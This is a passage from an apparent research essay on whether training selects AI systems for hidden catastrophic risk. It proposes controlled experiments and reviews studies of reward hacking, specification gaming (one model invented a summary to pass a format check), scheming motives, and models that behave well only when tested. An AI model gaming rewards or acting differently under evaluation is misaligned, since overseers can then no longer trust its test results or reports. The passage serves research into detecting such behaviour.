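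For example, suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying is then worth 1.6 on average, compared with a certain 1 for withdrawing. If a learner with the correct estimate sees five defaults in a row, its estimate falls to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or 0.94, and it withdraws. Any given five rounds have only a 0.03 percent chance of this, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. Once a learner has withdrawn, it sees the payoff from staying only when it happens to explore. Anand and colleagues conclude that staying was stable in the long run only when default was impossible. They also gave the decision to a large language model, which worked out the average payoffs from a written description. The risk of default barely changed its choices.

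The sceptic can fairly cite this as evidence that trial and error does not always favour risk, but it applies only when the learner experiences disasters. Rarer losses also take longer to turn a learner away from risk. With a 5 percent chance of default, a learner with the correct estimate would need seven defaults in a row to change its choice, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion. Learners that have never experienced a disaster will tend to overrate the risky option. Caution can also endanger the group, because withdrawing protects a single learner from default but forces the fund to sell assets at a loss when all 30 do it.

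### Missing premiums and built-in blind spots

Another objection is that many tasks may not reward hidden catastrophic risk. Taking on that risk raises the score only if safe behaviour lowers it in ordinary situations, and in Go and CoinRun safe behaviour appears to lower it little or not at all. D'Amour and colleagues likewise suggest that developers could often make models more reliable without lowering their ordinary accuracy.

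This objection is strong for tasks where a system can be safe and successful with little extra effort. It is weaker where precautions take time, money or computing power and the score penalizes their use. Even then, someone has to measure how much skipping precautions raises the score, because an optimizer may have no safer, slower candidate to reject.

The demonstrations are also artificial. Langosco and colleagues put every coin in the same place, the code researchers withheld large inputs, and the hedging researchers chose scores that allowed heavy losses. All of them knew roughly where to look for the weakness. Their experiments show what happens when training has a blind spot, but not how often ordinary training has one that a system can exploit for a higher score.

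But some blind spots arise without an experimenter. Nobody designed the doctors' ink marks as a trap, and LJM's investors compared funds by their returns in calm markets. The mouse experiments also show that a blind spot can be partial. However, the ink marks led to common mistakes and the mouse's habit earned no premium, so among these examples only LJM combines a premium with a rare disaster.

The sceptic's best remaining evidence is that many studies have looked for harmful effects of selection and found little. But most of them, including the studies with fresh test sets, measured average accuracy rather than rare, severe failures. A clean result can be misleading, as it was for the Go program KataGo. After its developer added positions from the ring attack to its training, KataGo defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that won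 91 percent of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.

A null result in one setting may not hold in another. The amount of variety needed in training, for example, differs between games. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels was enough to improve the agent's behaviour greatly, but in two of the three games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, it took about 10 percent. Such differences weaken the case against a drift towards hidden risk, but they are not evidence for one.

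### How much selection explains

Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization to depend mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to learn some patterns more easily than others. AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give selection a larger role in their behavioral selection model, published in December 2025. The model concerns advanced AI systems' motives, which they define as patterns inside a network that favour actions expected to lead to some result. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it.

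Suppose a coding agent earns a reward for every test its program passes, including tests that contain mistakes. An agent that only wants to write correct code will fail the mistaken tests, so training favours one that wants to pass them all. But an agent could earn just as much with other motives. It might want the reward itself, or it might have a long-term aim and seek reward only so that its developers will deploy it. It might also have a set of narrow habits that each work in one kind of task. These agents could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards.

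Selection does not favour one motive over another if both earn the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore also give weight to prior tendencies, such as what a network has absorbed from human writing and any bias in the training method towards simple patterns. They compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence adjusts an earlier belief without replacing it. They also do not expect training always to find the best-rewarded behaviour, and note that many current models never learn ways of cheating that would be rewarded because they never try them. On both points they are close to the sceptics. If equally rewarded motives carry very different risks, which one a model acquires is a case of underspecification.

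Critics argue that the model omits important influences. Advanced systems may change their motives by reflecting on them, and Mallen has since accepted that this could be the main influence. Companies also shape a system's character by training it on written descriptions of good conduct, which a theory of rewarded behaviour does not easily explain. One critic objected to the argument that scheming is likely because so many long-term aims would lead to it, saying that the number of possible aims matters little without an account of which networks training tends to produce.

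Mallen and Shlegeris themselves point out that the order of events in training may matter. If training penalizes an agent early for crude cheating, the agent may never try a subtler form that would have earned reward. They describe a second source of selection, the developers, who test a model before release and retrain it if they dislike what they find. This should remove bad motives that the tests reveal, but it could favour motives that lead a model to behave well only during testing.

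## Experiments that would settle the question

Existing experiments each vary one part of the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how often the rare case appeared in training, from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, but their agents never earned extra reward for ignoring the true goal. François and colleagues switched a speculative bet on and off by changing the score, but their networks always trained on many heavy losses. An experiment that varied both the extra reward for taking the hidden risk and whether disasters appeared in training could separate selection from the other explanations. A small simulated world is enough, and researchers could then look for the same patterns in real systems.

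### Ten routes and a bridge

Suppose an agent learns to deliver parcels on a map with ten routes of equal length, one of which crosses a bridge. Each delivery earns 1 point, minus a small penalty for steps wasted on random obstacles. On one day in 1,000, the bridge collapses under anyone crossing it, and the agent loses 100 points if it is on the bridge. An agent that always takes the bridge has an exposure of 1/1,000 × 100 = 0.1 points a day, and one that takes it a quarter of the time has an exposure of 0.025. Researchers can calculate an agent's exposure by counting its crossings, without waiting for a collapse.

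The routes are equally long because agents tend to learn short routes sooner, so a difference in length would act as a hidden premium. Each agent will probably settle on one route, so about a tenth of agents should settle on the bridge if nothing favours it. A pilot run can check this. An agent counts as exposed if it crosses the bridge on most days.

The experiment has four cells. In two of them, each crossing earns a bonus of 0.05 points. Crossing still loses 0.05 points a day on average, because the bonus covers only half the expected loss from collapses. The agents' scores come from a fixed list of days, which contains either no collapses or exactly one per 1,000 days. Researchers should also try lists drawn at random, since real samples contain disasters only by chance.

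Selection pressure can come from choosing among agents or from training them, and the experiment should test the two separately. To test the first, researchers train agents in groups of ten without the bonus or any collapses, score them on the list, and keep the best of each group. To test the second, they include the bonus and the collapses in the training reward and keep every agent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 paper on reward hacking, points out that picking the best of n outputs can only return an output the original model already produces. In this experiment, 35 percent of the groups would contain no exposed agent, so choosing the best of each group could not raise the exposed share above 65 percent, however large the bonus.

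Suppose the agents' scores follow a bell curve and the bonus equals one standard deviation. The best of ten agents is exposed about 29 percent of the time, and the best of 100 about 52 percent. With collapses on the list, the figure for the best of ten drops to about 2 percent. These results follow almost entirely from arithmetic, so the choosing stage mainly checks that the experiment works. The training stage is more informative, because nobody can calculate in advance whether training will find a small bonus before the network settles on another route. Researchers should repeat the training stage with smaller bonuses to find the smallest one that training picks up.

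Within each cell, the list can have 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 days, and the groups can have ten or 100 agents. Researchers can measure the effect of more training steps with almost no extra computation by saving each agent at several points in training. For every winner, researchers also pick an agent at random from those with the same ordinary skill, measured as the average score without the bonus or any collapses.

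### What each explanation predicts

The same world can contain a known example of each rival explanation. If the bridge is narrow and clumsy agents get stuck on it, skilled agents will use it more, so exposure becomes a by-product of skill. If crossing earns no bonus and the list is short, the optimizer has too little information to reject the bridge, which is small-sample neglect. Icy roads that appear only in the final test would reveal brittleness.

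*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses known cases to check that a measurement responds when it should. It also compares two samples from one unchanged model, which should show no difference. Researchers can run this second check here by splitting one cell in half and comparing the halves.

| Change | Selected for | By-product of skill | Small-sample neglect | Brittleness |
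|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the risk, no disasters in the sample | Exposed share rises from 10% to about 29% | No change | No change | No change |
| Winners compared with equally skilled agents | Winners more exposed | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Groups of 100 instead of ten | Rises to about 52% | Rises, but equally among matched agents | No change | No change |
| More days, drawn at random from the same source | Rises, then collapses | Rises, then collapses | Falls steadily | No change |
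| Missing disasters added | Weakness goes, and the ordinary score loses the bonus | Weakness goes, sometimes with some skill | Weakness goes at no cost | Weakness goes at little cost |

The percentages apply to choosing from a group. In training, taking more steps is equivalent to enlarging the group, and the selection hypothesis predicts that the exposed share rises with the number of steps as long as the list contains no collapse.

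Small-sample neglect can do a lot of damage without any premium. *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (2026) describes simulations in which 0.5 percent of cases belonged to a rare group. Of 4,096 validation sets with 128 cases each, 54 percent contained no cases from that group, compared with 8 percent of sets with 512 cases and none of those with 2,048. One data-preparation method had a slight advantage on the rare group, but choosing settings on the smallest sets turned that advantage into a large disadvantage.

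Researchers should write down beforehand what would count against each explanation:

- **Selection:** the bonus does not raise the exposed share, or winners are no more exposed than equally skilled agents.
- **By-product:** winners are more exposed than equally skilled agents, or the bonus raises exposure when skill stays the same.
- **Small-sample neglect:** exposure rises with the bonus, or survives in samples with many collapses.
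- **Brittleness:** the weakness responds to the bonus, or disappears when the sample grows without any new kind of day.

Several explanations can be true at once, so evidence for one does not rule out a contribution from another.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the exposed share is 10 percent without the bonus and 30 percent with it. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of runs n needed in each cell to detect a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂:

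n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two shares. At the usual 5 percent significance level z₁ is 1.96, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This gives

n = [1.96 × √0.32 + 0.842 × √0.30]² / 0.04 = 61.6

or 62 runs per cell. A 90 percent chance takes 82 runs per cell. For a rise from 10 to 20 percent, even an 80 percent chance takes 199.

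Selection also predicts that the bonus matters much less when the sample contains collapses. Testing this means comparing two differences, which takes about 80 runs in each of the four cells. A plan with 82 runs per cell, or 328 in all, is enough for both tests. A null result would also be informative, because if the true share were 10 percent with and without the bonus, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points, small enough to rule out a 20-point rise.

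With five runs per cell, an exact test would detect the rise only about 2 percent of the time. Small numbers of runs can also produce false positives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari-playing agents in which simply comparing results from five runs per game gave false positives more than half the time. Hu and Tang needed only eight runs per condition to show that larger selection sets reduce overstated gains, but the effect was large and they measured a continuous score, whereas an agent that settles on one route gives little more than a yes-or-no result.

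Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the result looks good produces false positives. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a factorial experiment on reward hacking, one condition ran past its planned number of runs. The analysis used at most ten runs from each condition, regardless of the results.

The courier experiment would need about 1,800 agents. The choosing stage needs 820, because all four conditions can score the same 82 groups of ten, and the training stage needs 984 for three list lengths. With groups of 100, the choosing stage would need 8,200 agents, but such agents take little compute to train. All the experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* ran on ordinary processors, and *JaxMARL* (2023) reports that training many agents in parallel on one device was up to 12,500 times faster than an older method in a simple environment.

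Experiments with small language models take more compute, but a project of about this size already exists. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how models learn to exploit loopholes in tests of code. They made 325 training runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours, or 28 per run. They varied the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, but did not test combinations of a premium and rare disasters.

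### Following one model through training

A developer can't train a frontier model 328 times, but can save perhaps 20 checkpoints (versions of the model) during one run. Researchers can then measure each checkpoint's ordinary skill on tasks where taking the risk brings no advantage, and its exposure to catastrophic risk on a separate set of tasks. If training selects for exposure, exposure should keep rising after ordinary skill levels off, mostly on tasks where taking the risk helps. If exposure is a by-product of skill, it should level off when skill does. If it is a neutral weakness, it may drift up or down, but it shouldn't grow most on the tasks where taking the risk helps.

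*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports the simplest version of this comparison. The researchers tested four open models before and after reinforcement learning, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. For example, one model invented a summary of a missing article because the scoring program checked only the format. Training raised the rate of such exploits by 32 to 170 percent. The average rise was 301 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent in the others. Because the comparison covers only two points in time, it cannot show whether exploits kept increasing after skill stopped improving. The researchers left the study of how the rate changes during training to future work.

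Deng and colleagues recorded that course step by step, noting when a model first exploited the loophole in at least half of its attempts. Models that exploited it more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. Even the median of five runs typically differed from the median of five others by 24 percent. Even a long series of checkpoints from a single run is therefore weak evidence.

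A better design is to copy the model at some checkpoint, then train one copy with the original reward and the other with a reward that gives no credit for the risk. The copies start with identical skill and exposure, so each is a matched baseline for the other. Repeating the split with several random seeds shows how much the copies diverge by chance.

The split also avoids a problem with comparing tasks inside one run. All the tasks share the same network, so training on tasks where taking a risk is rewarded may also change behaviour on tasks where it isn't. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference.

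### Repairing the weakness

A repair test starts with a finished model that has a known weakness. Researchers make three copies and give each the same amount of extra training. The first copy trains on the cases missing from the original training, the second on more ordinary cases, and the third on rare cases that are equally hard but unrelated to the weakness. If the weakness had raised the model's score on ordinary cases, that score should fall more in the first copy than in the other two. If it falls equally in the first and third, the more likely cause of the drop is that the network had more to learn.

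The ordinary score must come from the old, incomplete tests. Zheng and colleagues came close to running a repair test when they trained code models with stricter rewards, but they measured the overall solve rate on the full tests. Slow programs fail those tests, so the solve rate does not reflect their advantage on small inputs.

Researchers can then remove the added cases and continue training. A weakness that raises the score should come back, because training still favors it. A neutral weakness may also return if the model forgets what it learned, but it should return about as often when the researchers also remove any score advantage from the weakness.

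Extra training at the end is a substitute for training from the start with the missing cases included, and König and colleagues warn that such a substitute can measure a different effect. In privacy research, for instance, repeated fine-tuning on the same data makes models memorize more than a single pass during their original training would, which exaggerates how much private information they leak. Training a smaller model both ways would show whether late training gives a similar answer to training from the start.

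### What could mislead the researchers

An agent's exposure can seem to rise when only its ability has risen. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that an agent which fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that, before reinforcement learning, some models were too weak to get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. Experimenters can control for ability by instructing each checkpoint to take the risk, then to avoid it, and comparing only tasks that every checkpoint can complete both ways. For agents that cannot follow instructions, the comparison with equally skilled agents has to serve as the control.

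Nobody can compute exposure exactly in the checkpoint series or the repair test, so every version should get the same number of search attempts. Researchers should report how large a change the search could have missed and list each kind of failure separately. When Kaplan trained two models on harmful advice, the models became more self-interested and complied more often with harmful requests, but an average over all the test questions would have hidden the change.

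A model may also behave differently when it is tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open models all represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently internally. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that recognizing a test changes behaviour by different amounts and in different directions from model to model. If this recognition develops during training, exposure could seem to rise or fall when only behaviour in tests has changed.

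Kaplan found a related problem in a model that reasons before answering. After training on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful, the model answered no worse than one trained on correct advice. But with its reasoning switched off, it gave worse answers the more harmful advice it had seen. Kaplan's questions were recognizable as tests, and although there was no sign that this had shaped the results, Kaplan could not rule it out. Experimenters should therefore test checkpoints with reasoning on and off, and on tasks that look like ordinary use. The courier agents are probably too simple to have either problem.

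The courier experiment's main weakness is that the researchers create the premium themselves. A positive result would show that training can pick up a premium of a given size, but not that real tasks offer one. Small models may also respond to the premium differently from large ones. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a useful middle step, in which researchers trained small open language models by reinforcement learning in simple grid worlds. They could not isolate the effect of reward in a frontier model because companies keep their training recipes secret.

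### Whether real tasks pay for risk

To estimate a real premium, researchers can make the system take a precaution that it usually skips on ordinary tasks. For example, they could force a coding agent that deletes files without a backup to make one first. The premium is the resulting drop in the agent's score, including any penalty for extra time. For trading agents, researchers can instead subtract the returns of a standard cautious strategy from the agent's returns, as François and colleagues did, and average the difference over periods without a crash.

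The tasks should be a random sample of those used in training. If researchers chose tasks with known loopholes, they would again be introducing the reward for risk themselves. If none of 300 randomly chosen tasks rewarded the risk, researchers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all the training tasks do.

A small drop in performance caused by a precaution is hard to measure. If an agent passes 60 percent of its tests, detecting a one-percentage-point change takes about 37,500 attempts with the precaution and as many without it. Running the same tasks both ways reduces this to about 3,900 tasks if the precaution changes the outcome of only 5 percent of them.

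Forcing a system to take a precaution may also overstate how much the precaution lowers its ordinary score, because the system has had no chance to learn to use it efficiently. In the Minesweeper experiment by Arora and colleagues, the model given a moderate reward for safe play finished more boards than the model given none. Researchers should therefore retrain the system with the precaution in place and measure the ordinary score again. If the loss disappears, the system was skipping a precaution that it could have learned to take without lowering its score.
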